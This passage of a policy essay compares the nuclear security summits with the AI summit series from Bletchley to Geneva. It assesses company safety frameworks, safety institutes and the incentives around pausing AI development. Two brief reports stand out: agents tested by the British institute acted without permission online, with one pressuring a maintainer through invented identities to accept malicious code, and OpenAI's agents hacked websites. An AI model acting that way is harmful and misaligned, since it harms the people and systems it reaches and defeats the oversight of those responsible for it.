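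Governments were less willing to promise not to bring the material back. In 2016 some wanted to formally declare South America, Southeast Asia and Central and Eastern Europe free of HEU, since the countries there had none left or soon would have none. Holgate writes that the attempt failed because some countries wanted to keep the option of powering naval ships with HEU, or perhaps using it for energy. Further removals have mostly stalled, because the countries that still have civilian HEU are unwilling to give it up or lack a technical substitute.

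Treaty law has also lasted. The amended convention had 137 members by December 2025, and its duties continue whether or not leaders are paying attention. South Africa, which still has HEU and has often been sceptical of nuclear security efforts, joined in 2024. But membership has nearly stopped growing. Only Mongolia joined in 2025, compared with 15 countries in 2016. The convention also has no means of enforcement, so a member can neglect its duties without penalty.

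Training centres have survived for more practical reasons. More than 20 new ones opened during the summit years. Each has a building, staff and a budget in its home country, which give a ministry there its own reason to keep it going. A centre can also teach people to inspect a fence or investigate smuggling without any agreement on disarmament. In 2012 the IAEA set up a network for such centres, which now includes 92 institutions from 71 countries, far more countries than attended any summit. South Korea's academy alone has trained over 600 officials from 30 countries.

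These numbers do not show how good the training is or whether the officials use it. The centres also need money every year, unlike a reactor that has already switched fuel. The IAEA opened its own training centre at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, in 2023 and held 46 events there in one recent reporting year. Holgate writes that the agency is nevertheless struggling to offer all the courses it had planned.

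## Bletchley and Seoul, 2023–2024: the first AI summits beside the nuclear ones

In November 2023, seven years after the last nuclear summit, British prime minister Rishi Sunak hosted governments and technology companies at Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. South Korea and Britain co-hosted a second summit in May 2024.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

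Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part, including the United States and China. Sunak's summit had little more than half as many countries as Obama's, but it also included people from outside government. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts the total at about 150 people, including company executives, academics and representatives of civil society.

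The countries at Bletchley recognised in a joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control it. They agreed to study the risks together and to develop policies at home. They set no deadline, no country took on a task of its own, and the text uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. The leaders in Washington in 2010 issued an equally cautious communiqué, but they also adopted a Work Plan and brought more than 70 national pledges.

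On the second day, all the countries supported an independent report on the state of the science, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. Some countries and companies also agreed that day that governments should help test the next generation of models before release. Cuéllar (2023) writes in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that China signed this testing agreement. The British government attributes it only to "a number of countries", so Cuéllar may have confused it with the declaration.

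The companies were slow to provide access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024, nearly six months after the Bletchley summit. According to that report, three of four major developers that had agreed to the tests had still not given the British testers access to models before release.

### Seoul, May 2024

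On May 21, 2024, Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired an online meeting of leaders, and ministers met the next day. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, but China signed neither. The texts are in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

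The leaders made innovation and inclusivity goals of the series alongside safety. They also declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety. The ministers planned to identify thresholds beyond which an AI system's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. The dangers they named included AI systems that help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, for which they cited Resolution 1540, which also covers nuclear material.

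The most detailed promises in Seoul came from 16 companies, which signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

### The two designs compared

| Feature | Nuclear summits, 2010–2016 | Bletchley and Seoul, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | President Obama, at all four summits | Prime Minister Sunak, at both |
| Level of attendance | Mostly heads of state or government (38 of 47 countries in 2010) | A few leaders with ministers and executives at Bletchley; leaders online for Seoul |
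| Preparation | A year for the first summit, with sherpas negotiating texts and embassies seeking pledges | Five months for the first summit, with published objectives, discussion papers and consultations |
| Scope | Keeping nuclear material, mainly civilian, from terrorists | Risks of frontier AI; innovation and inclusivity added at Seoul |
| Membership | 47 countries, later 53 | 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley; fewer signatories at Seoul |
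| Form of pledge | Communiqués, house gifts and gift baskets | Declarations by governments and a joint pledge by companies |
| Reporting | Free-form national reports from nearly all participants | Each company publishes its own framework; no national reports |
| Interval | Two years | Six months, then nine |
| Planned end | Yes, in 2016 | None |

Attendance matters because the nuclear summits worked largely through the pressure that a leader's trip put on officials at home. At Bletchley's closing session, Cuéllar saw Sunak, the Italian prime minister, the president of the European Commission and the American vice president. Most other governments only had to prepare a minister for Bletchley, and leaders only had to join a call for Seoul.

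Chief executives also came to Bletchley, and they may have been the more important guests, since they decide when to release a model. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues write in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025) that the summits gave safety teams inside AI companies more influence. This would be the same effect American officials noticed in government ministries before 2010. The claim is plausible but hard to check from outside the companies, and one of the paper's co-authors, Bengio, led the summit's scientific report.

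The British government announced its summit in June 2023, which left less than five months to prepare. It used the time mainly to build agreement about the risks. It published five objectives in September and a paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI in late October, and bodies such as the Royal Society held discussions. Obama's officials had to win over doubters too, but they had unfinished projects to offer as pledges. Few governments in 2023 had anything comparable to finish. One of the few joint funding pledges at Bletchley was an £80 million programme for AI in Africa, backed by Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation and aimed mostly at development.

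The countries agreed on a declaration with China present, but it required little of them, and they accepted in it that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". The nuclear communiqués had kept Russia's and China's support in much the same way.

The short intervals suited a fast-changing technology. Velasco and colleagues think they kept governments and companies accountable, because promises made at one summit were due at the next. However, this depends on the next host wanting to follow up on those promises. Obama attended every nuclear summit and hosted the last, but Sunak's government lost office in July 2024, seven months before the companies' deadline, and the French hosts had other priorities. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says one original aim of the series was to give companies a venue to present and improve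 their safety frameworks. France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda well beyond safety.

### The companies' joint pledge

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the closest thing in the AI summit series to a gift basket. The 16 original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They included firms from the United States, Europe, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one from China, Zhipu.ai.

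AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in a database of AI policy documents, has the full text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the summit in France, which opened on February 10, 2025. In the framework, the company would:

- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and explain how it had chosen them
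- describe how it would keep the risks below those thresholds
- say what it would do if a model reached them
- make people inside the company responsible for all this, and give them the resources.

The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard was good enough. No government had promised anything as strong in the Bletchley Declaration. The companies also said they would follow current best practice on matters such as protecting unreleased models from theft and having experts attack their systems to find weaknesses. They could change their approach as the science developed, as long as they published their reasons.

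This pledge had several features of the stronger nuclear baskets. It required companies to publish something definite by a fixed date, and anyone could check whether they had. A company that disliked the terms could stay out without weakening them for the rest. Others could sign later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records new signatories on February 7, 2025, three days before the French summit. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 organisations, including the chip maker NVIDIA. The other three new signatories appear to be Magic, 01.AI and MiniMax.

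The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge but did not sign it. The states that signed gift baskets at the nuclear summits could regulate their own reactor operators, but the AI pledge was made by the companies themselves, and no government undertook to check on them or to act if they broke it. The companies also did not agree on a common form of reporting like the one Britain had used for its information-security basket.

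A common form does exist outside the summits. In February 2025 the G7 countries launched a questionnaire on seven areas of AI safety and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index*. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had completed the questionnaire by June 2026, but Meta, xAI and Mistral had not.

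### How many frameworks, and how good

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the results at the deadline. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that the group found six of the 16 companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The Midas Project (2025) gave no company a grade above B-minus and failed six.

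By the end of 2025, ten of the original 16 signatories and two of the four that signed later had published a framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI of all 12 frameworks then in existence. The study lists six signatories that had published nothing: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu). IBM and Samsung are neither on that list nor on its list of companies with frameworks. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published in mid-2026, so missing the deadline seems to have had few consequences for companies.

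A fulfilment rate of about 60 percent is well below the 90 percent that observers reported for the nuclear pledges of 2010. The comparison is a little unfair to the companies because they all made the same promise, while each government chose its own pledge.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Low scores are unsurprising, since the older industries had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, so most could have scored much higher by adopting what their competitors had already written. The scores cover only the companies' written frameworks. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42,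 which came third.

The main weakness was vagueness, as in the nuclear texts. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would decide. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, although thresholds were central to the Seoul pledge. Some frameworks also became weaker without a clear explanation. xAI's draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

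The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally in the extreme case, sometimes making a pause depend on what competitors do. The companies might reply that the Seoul text allowed them to revise their approach, but a reader in 2024 would have understood its promise "not to develop or deploy" as holding regardless of what rivals did.

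Legislators have given the frameworks some of the force they lacked. At Bletchley, several participants had already suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Companies can now show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Velasco and colleagues say that the code built on the summit commitments. Mistral has signed it, so it must give the AI Office a framework that it has not published. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it. The nuclear summits' gift baskets carried no comparable penalty, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation under SB 53 is unclear.

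### AI safety institutes as house gifts

The closest governments came to house gifts was founding AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and the United States each announced one at the time of the Bletchley summit. In the Seoul leaders' declaration, ten countries and the EU supported creating more institutes and linking them in a network, which began later that year. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. All but Kenya had signed the declaration. Germany and Italy also signed it but are not in the network.

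An institute can be undone more easily than a shipment of uranium because, like the nuclear training centres, it needs money and political support every year. The American institute shows how quickly that support can change. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security and competitiveness. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, says that in November 2026 the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its test results. Former officials said that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. The center's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart received.

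The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is faring much better, but it cannot make a company fix a model or delay a release. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) points out that it also depends on companies for access, so a company it criticizes harshly could refuse to let it test the next model. The IAEA's reviewers similarly depend on invitations. Testing also has its own dangers. In July 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents it was evaluating had acted without permission on the live internet. One of them tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. The institute had given the agents internet access and had not watched them closely.

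Germany is a late addition. Its government decided on June 8, 2026, to set up an institute, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). By September, four cities were competing to host it, and the government had not settled what it would do when the institute's researchers found a serious risk.

In December 2025 the network's members dropped "safety" from its name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The British AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports on the network's meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The members had just completed their first joint guidance, which covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, get a model to show its full abilities and make results comparable.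 The guidance resembles the practice guides that Japan's transport group wrote for nuclear shipments. The network has produced more than the Nuclear Security Contact Group did, probably because its members are working institutes with their own staff and a shared technical problem. But the network is only two years old, and the Contact Group did not visibly falter until its fourth year.

### Did the summits cause these steps?

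The useful tests for the nuclear pledges were whether a step came just before a summit, whether it was already planned, and whether participants did more than non-participants.

The scientific report is the clearest example of a result that depended on a summit. Britain commissioned it for the Bletchley summit, the participating countries were represented on its advisory panel, and an interim version was ready for Seoul. Scientists might have written something similar anyway, but they would have been very unlikely to get the backing of 28 governments, including China's, without a summit.

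The timing also suggests that the summit influenced the companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all published safety policies on October 27, 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit, and seven competitors would be unlikely to pick the same day by chance. The UK government said in a statement to Parliament that it had used the run-up to the summit to encourage leading companies to publish these policies.

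The case is weaker for other steps from the same weeks. Cuéllar credits the summit with spurring an American executive order on AI, a G7 code of conduct and a UN panel of experts. The executive order was long and detailed, and the G7 code came out of a separate process under Japan. Officials must have been working on both well before they knew what Bletchley would produce, so the summit is more likely to have affected their timing than their contents. Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, which had helped Britain prepare the summit, so he had some reason to rate its influence highly.

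The summits' effect on the institutes is harder to judge. Every member of the network attended Bletchley, but Britain had invited the countries most active in AI, which were the most likely to found institutes anyway. Britain launched its own institute at Bletchley, but the summit gave the launch an audience and may not have been the reason for it. Germany attended Bletchley and signed both Seoul texts, yet took another two years to found an institute. Wählisch writes that the subject gained wider attention in Germany when people began to worry that criminals could use Claude Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic, to attack German banks. That worry may have influenced Germany more than the two summits did.

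The table sorts the companies by what they had done on frameworks before Seoul. It combines the British government's October 2023 list with the findings of Stelling and colleagues.

| Companies | Number | Published a framework by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original signatories with a safety policy before Bletchley | 7 | 6 |
| Other original signatories | 9 | 4 |
| Later signatories | 4 | 2 |
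| Companies that never signed | Not counted | 0 |

Only signatories published frameworks, which suggests that the pledge mattered. Alibaba and DeepSeek, for example, neither signed nor published. But a company that already meant to publish had every reason to sign, and the companies that had been active before Bletchley were also the most likely to keep the pledge. An OpenAI executive mentions in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that the company had adopted its framework in 2023. OpenAI used the Seoul summit mainly to present existing work, as Egypt and Malaysia did at the first nuclear summit.

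The Seoul pledge is most likely to have influenced the four original signatories that published a framework but were not among the seven in 2023: Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI. Three of them scored below the median in the SaferAI study, and Cohere and Naver had the two lowest scores. The pledge probably led some companies to write a framework that they would not otherwise have written, or not as soon, but the better frameworks mostly came from companies that had started before the pledge.

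## Paris, New Delhi and the road to Geneva, 2025–2026: a widening series with no planned end

By February 2025, when the companies' safety frameworks were due, the AI summits had already begun to move away from the severe risks that the frameworks addressed. By the end of 2026, the summits were much larger, covered many more subjects and had hosts arranged until 2028.

### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. Velasco and colleagues expected more than 90 countries to attend, about three times as many as at Bletchley Park, and expected separate discussions of subjects such as the future of work. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) mentions two more subjects: the energy and water that AI consumes, and the need for good AI tools in less common languages.

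Perlo, a policy analyst at the French Center for AI Security, found more discord than agreement about AI's risks and called the summit's declaration "watery". The United States and Britain did not sign it. Vice President JD Vance used his Paris speech to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity", as White House science adviser Michael Kratsios put it a year later (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The British government, by contrast, said that the text did not deal enough with national security and lacked practical clarity on global governance.

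### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit, held from February 16 to 20, 2026, was far larger. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people at the conference and its exhibition, according to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026). More than 100 countries sent representatives.

Fewer leaders came than these numbers suggest. NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) counted at least 20 heads of state and government. Attendees also noticed fewer of the top officials and executives who make policy than at earlier summits. By contrast, most countries at the first nuclear summit had sent their leader.

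The summit's main result was a widely endorsed declaration. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations as supporters when the summit closed. The official text, published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* gives 91, so a few endorsements probably arrived late. The official list includes the United States, Britain, China and Russia, as well as Iran and Israel, which never attended a nuclear summit together. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley Park, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from it.

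The text commits them to very little. It covers seven subjects, including science, skills and energy efficiency, and the governments mostly "take note" of charters, platforms and guides on each. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the words "safety" or "risk", which were both central to the Bletchley Declaration. A short paragraph on security mentions the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practices. The declaration does not mention the thresholds for severe risk that ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready for Paris.

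*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two new voluntary commitments by AI companies. The companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to test their systems better in underrepresented languages and cultures. Both commitments are sensible, but neither follows up on the Seoul pledge about severe risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that loss of control and national security were discussed "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but did not reach the official outcome.

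The summit did better as a business event. India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years, and the Indian conglomerate Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years. Nolan writes that the meeting often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

### What the wider agenda bought

Inviting many countries avoids the resentment that the nuclear summits caused among those left out. Velasco and colleagues see the same danger for AI if people come to see the AI summits as "a small club of rich countries". A government that has endorsed a declaration cannot easily dismiss it as instructions from other countries.

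A broad agenda also gives more governments a reason to attend. The United States and China together control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan, and many delegates in New Delhi worried about depending on them. Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, argued that every government and hospital needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". For most of the 87 countries, such questions are more pressing than thresholds for models that no one in those countries is building.

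Variety may also protect the series from the fatigue that set in at the nuclear summits, with their single narrow subject.

*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, goes further and welcomes the shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. The benefits deserve a summit, but the hazards are no longer theoretical. By November 2026, OpenAI's agents had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal, and other companies had reported similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

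### What it cost

Chatham House calls the summit's membership "bloated" and says that safety and security now compete for attention with promises to spread AI faster. It predicted that overcrowding would keep the main meeting from making tangible progress on international governance, and the declaration a few days later proved it right. It would rather have smaller expert or regional meetings develop solutions and large summits spread them afterwards. It still agrees with other experts that an imperfect summit is better than none.

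The nuclear record supports Chatham House's argument about the agenda more than its argument about the number of participants. The fifty governments at the nuclear summits also produced vague communiqués, and a summit with 87 countries could still have had gift baskets, the joint pledges made by smaller groups of countries. Ten governments in New Delhi could, for example, have promised to give their testing institutes more money by a fixed date, but the hosts had chosen to focus on other topics.

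The change of subject harmed follow-up most. At the nuclear summits, governments reported in 2012 on what they had promised in 2010, and each communiqué built on the one before. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention any earlier AI summit. A company that had never published the framework it promised in Seoul could attend in 2026, sign a promise about languages and announce a data centre without having to explain why.

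### The American refusal and the Russian boycott

The nuclear summits lost Russia's support in 2016, and the AI summits lost that of the United States in 2025. Each series could hardly do without the country it lost. Russia, which was also in conflict with the West over Ukraine, stayed away from the 2016 summit, citing American control of the process. The United States sent its vice president to Paris but refused to sign the summit declaration because it disliked the direction of the discussion.

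At the nuclear summits, the other 52 countries went ahead in 2016 with plans that Russia had objected to, and Russia later worked against those plans at the IAEA. The AI summits instead moved closer to the American position, and the United States signed a year after Paris.

The United States gave up nothing by signing the declaration. On February 20, before it was issued, Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to an AFP report carried by TheNigeriaLawyer. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists this rejection among the main themes of his speech. He could say this and still endorse the declaration because it promised to respect national sovereignty and created nothing with governing authority.

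The American refusal was probably not the only reason for the weak text. India wanted investment and a larger role for developing countries regardless of the US position, and France had already widened the agenda before Vance spoke. But the episode suggests that organizers can win back a country's signature by dropping the content it objected to. The nuclear summits lost Russia because they kept their plans, though much of the content faded anyway.

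Chatham House mentions a more serious loss, the lack of US backing for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a project the United States had supported at Bletchley. Russia did roughly the opposite, leaving the nuclear summits but staying active for some years in the Global Initiative. The United States also continues some practical cooperation through its AI institute, which still belongs to the international testing network.

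### A series without a leading sponsor

President Trump has since repeated the American objection in stronger terms. On September 22, 2026, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). On November 19 he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He added, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation".

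*Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (Business Standard, 2026) has "robust" where AFP, as printed in Hürriyet Daily News, has "globalist". "Robust" would make the warning an objection to strict rules of any kind, but "globalist" fits better with the UN speech.

At the same talks, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control and for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The setting was unpromising because the United States had just moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips.

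Trump's position is compatible with some of what the nuclear summits did. The summits created no global regulator, and their house gifts were voluntary. An American president who wants to manage AI's "bad elements" could pledge, for example, to protect unreleased models from theft without accepting any international rule.

However, somebody has to ask for such pledges, as American officials did before the 2010 summit, and no government now does this for AI. Sunak came closest, but he left office in 2024. Velasco and colleagues point out that the early hosts also had expertise in advanced AI that later hosts may lack.

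The nuclear summits depended so much on one president that they could hardly outlive his term. The AI summits have the advantage of not relying on such a sponsor, and have already survived Sunak's defeat and the American refusal to sign the Paris declaration. But they survived partly because each host could decide what its summit was about.

### Preparing for Geneva

President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028 (Swissinfo (2026)). The series therefore has no planned end, but the gaps between summits have grown from six months to nine and then twelve, and the gap before Geneva will be sixteen months.

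The Geneva summit will take place on June 21 and 22, 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two equal priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress, and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety is back on the agenda, but the wording is broad enough to cover almost anything.

In August 2026 the Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti to lead the work. She ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025 and has experience getting many governments to pay for a shared scientific institution. The government expects the summit to cost nearly 6 million francs and says sponsors may not influence its agenda or political results (ICTjournal, *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, was confident the summit would succeed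 despite its fairly small budget (Netzwoche, *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel*, 2026).

The Swiss have had more time to prepare than the British did. In Paris in February 2025, Rösti expressed interest in hosting. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), a January 2026 press release, reports that his department had finished its initial preparations in close collaboration with India. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, officials told a meeting that spring that the format and scope were still open. The government settled the general direction only in August, ten months before the summit. Its announcements describe preparatory events open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. These events are useful for collecting ideas, but the announcements do not mention the private lobbying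 for national pledges that produced many of the house gifts.

In a *Parldigi direkt* column of November 25, 2026, Andrey (2026), a Green member of the Swiss parliament, writes that the summit must leave behind more than a group photo. Andrey asks for standards, independent testing, and an international basis for handling extreme AI risks, like those for nuclear energy and large banks. The model is Basel, where officials have negotiated rules for the world's banks for over fifty years. Members of every parliamentary group have put forward a motion along these lines, and the government recommends accepting it.

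Switzerland can provide a neutral place to meet, which Velasco and colleagues consider important for attracting the major AI powers. It is less able to put pressure on other governments. The Swiss presidency changes hands every year, so Parmelin will no longer hold it when the summit opens, and few leaders will travel to Geneva just to appear with his successor. Rules for extreme risks would also need support from the United States, whose president has just said he opposes them.

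### Who could inherit the work

The leaders at the nuclear summits had set an end date, so they had to choose bodies to continue their work. The AI summits have no planned end and have never had to make that choice, but four bodies already do related work. The UN General Assembly created two of them in August 2025.

| Body | Mandate | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Forty experts review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report | May not prescribe policy; does not test models or collect pledges |
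| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments and others discuss cooperation and share good practice | No power to make or enforce rules |
| OECD | Develops shared policy principles and publishes comparable information, including companies' answers on AI safety | China is not a member |
| International network of AI institutes | Ten members develop common methods for testing advanced AI | China is not a member; cannot require companies to give access or make changes |

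The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, announced in February 2026 that the panel had been formed. It could take over the job of the International AI Safety Report, and Chatham House thinks such scientific work can build trust between rival countries. The panel's wider mandate may make this harder, because its yearly report will have to cover everything else that AI affects as well as severe risks.

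The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). It has the legitimacy that the early summits lacked. But with so many participants, agreeing on a text may be as hard as it was at the IAEA's nuclear security conference in 2024. Two months after the Dialogue met, Guterres was still asking leading AI countries to share information about safety risks and calling for an international framework to manage them.

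The OECD and the network of institutes are smaller and more practical, and the network has already published joint guidance on testing. Both exclude China, whose companies build some of the most capable models. Velasco and colleagues warn that China might feel excluded and participate less if the summits relied heavily on the network.

None of the four is responsible for asking governments and companies whether they kept their summit promises. The nuclear summits left the same gap when they ended, and many pledges faded when nobody asked about them. The AI summits are also starting from a weaker position. In 2016 leaders could turn to the IAEA, which had its own staff and decades of experience, yet their Action Plans achieved only some of what they had hoped.

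Perlo wants governments to start drafting binding AI agreements well before they all agree on the danger. He draws this lesson from the UN climate conferences, which have met since 1995 and also have no end date. The conferences have a treaty and a permanent secretariat, yet they needed 21 sessions to reach the Paris Agreement, which Perlo considers inadequate. The climate record also shows the limits of his proposal, because the United States never ratified the binding Kyoto Protocol. A summit series without a treaty or a secretariat has even less to keep its work going between meetings.

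### The Oxford proposal

Velasco and colleagues, a group led from Oxford University, published a paper shortly before the Paris summit proposing a structure for the series. One of the main authors, Henry de Zoete, had organised the British side of the first two summits, and a co-author works for Google DeepMind. These ties are reason for a little caution about the paper's praise for those summits and its recommendation of a place for leading companies. Its main ideas can still be compared with what happened at the nuclear summits.

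The paper proposes two tracks. A small track would deal only with advanced AI, and a wider one would discuss how AI can serve the public. Countries would qualify for the small track by published criteria, such as their AI capabilities and whether leading developers fall under their laws. The paper suggests the EU and 15 countries, including the United States, China and India.

The nuclear record supports publishing the criteria, which the White House did not do in 2010, and giving the hardest subject its own meeting. But countries in the second track would attend the summit without having a say in its agreements on advanced AI, so some of the old resentment would remain. A text that needs approval from both Washington and Beijing could also be as weak as a nuclear communiqué. The first track would therefore need something like gift baskets, which the paper does not recommend.

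The previous, current and next hosts would agree on a multi-year plan, and the countries in the first track would choose hosts two years ahead. Something like this is already happening. India helped Switzerland prepare, and the United Arab Emirates learned in early 2026 that it would host in 2028.

At the nuclear summits, the three host countries worked together to produce the 2014 pledge on implementation, but they already agreed on the subject. France and India also worked together, as co-chairs in Paris, yet the focus on severe risks disappeared. Hosts can pass on a plan only if they want the same thing, so the committee of first-track countries that the paper proposes to keep advanced AI on the agenda matters more than the three hosts. Russia's complaint in 2014 about special rights for host countries shows that even a useful arrangement of this kind can annoy other countries.

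A small permanent team would stay from one summit to the next, keep records and help each new host. It could also track commitments, which Velasco and colleagues list among a secretariat's possible tasks. The evidence from the nuclear summits is strongest for this part, since pledges faded and the Contact Group declined once nobody had the job of keeping them going.

A team of this kind could have sent reminders and published who had replied, but it could not have made anyone care about the answer. The paper is therefore right to combine it with annual summits and a smaller progress meeting between them, much like the sherpas' meetings between nuclear summits.

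The paper recommended that governments name the next three hosts and begin setting up the team within six months. Nearly two years later, hosts have been named through 2028, but governments have announced no permanent team, and Swiss government departments are preparing the Geneva summit themselves under Gianotti. One reason may be that a host gains prestige from its own summit, while a permanent staff would spend much of its time reminding people of promises made at other countries' summits.

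## Where nuclear materials and frontier AI differ

A permanent team like the one Velasco and colleagues propose would help much less if a country lost out by keeping a promise its rivals ignored. Countries rarely had that worry at the nuclear summits.

### Why guarding uranium pays and pausing AI may not

As Tobey argued when discussing house gifts, countries' interests coincide in nuclear security, whereas a government that acts alone on arms control, trade or climate policy can fall behind. Good security also costs little compared with the cost of a nuclear attack, or even with the budget for most nuclear operations.

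Some invented numbers show the difference from AI. If a country spends 1 to guard its nuclear material and avoids 5 in expected damage, it gains 4, whatever other countries do.

Now suppose two rival countries are each deciding whether to pause frontier AI development. Each pause makes both countries safer, which is worth 2 to each. But if only one country pauses, an advantage worth 4 also shifts from it to the rival that continues.

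| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | Country 4, rival 4 | Country −2, rival 6 |
| Country continues | Country 6, rival −2 | Country 0, rival 0 |

If the rival pauses, the country gets 4 by pausing and 6 by continuing. If the rival continues, the country gets −2 by pausing and 0 by continuing. Continuing is better by 2 in both cases. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries continue and get 0, although each would get 4 if both paused.

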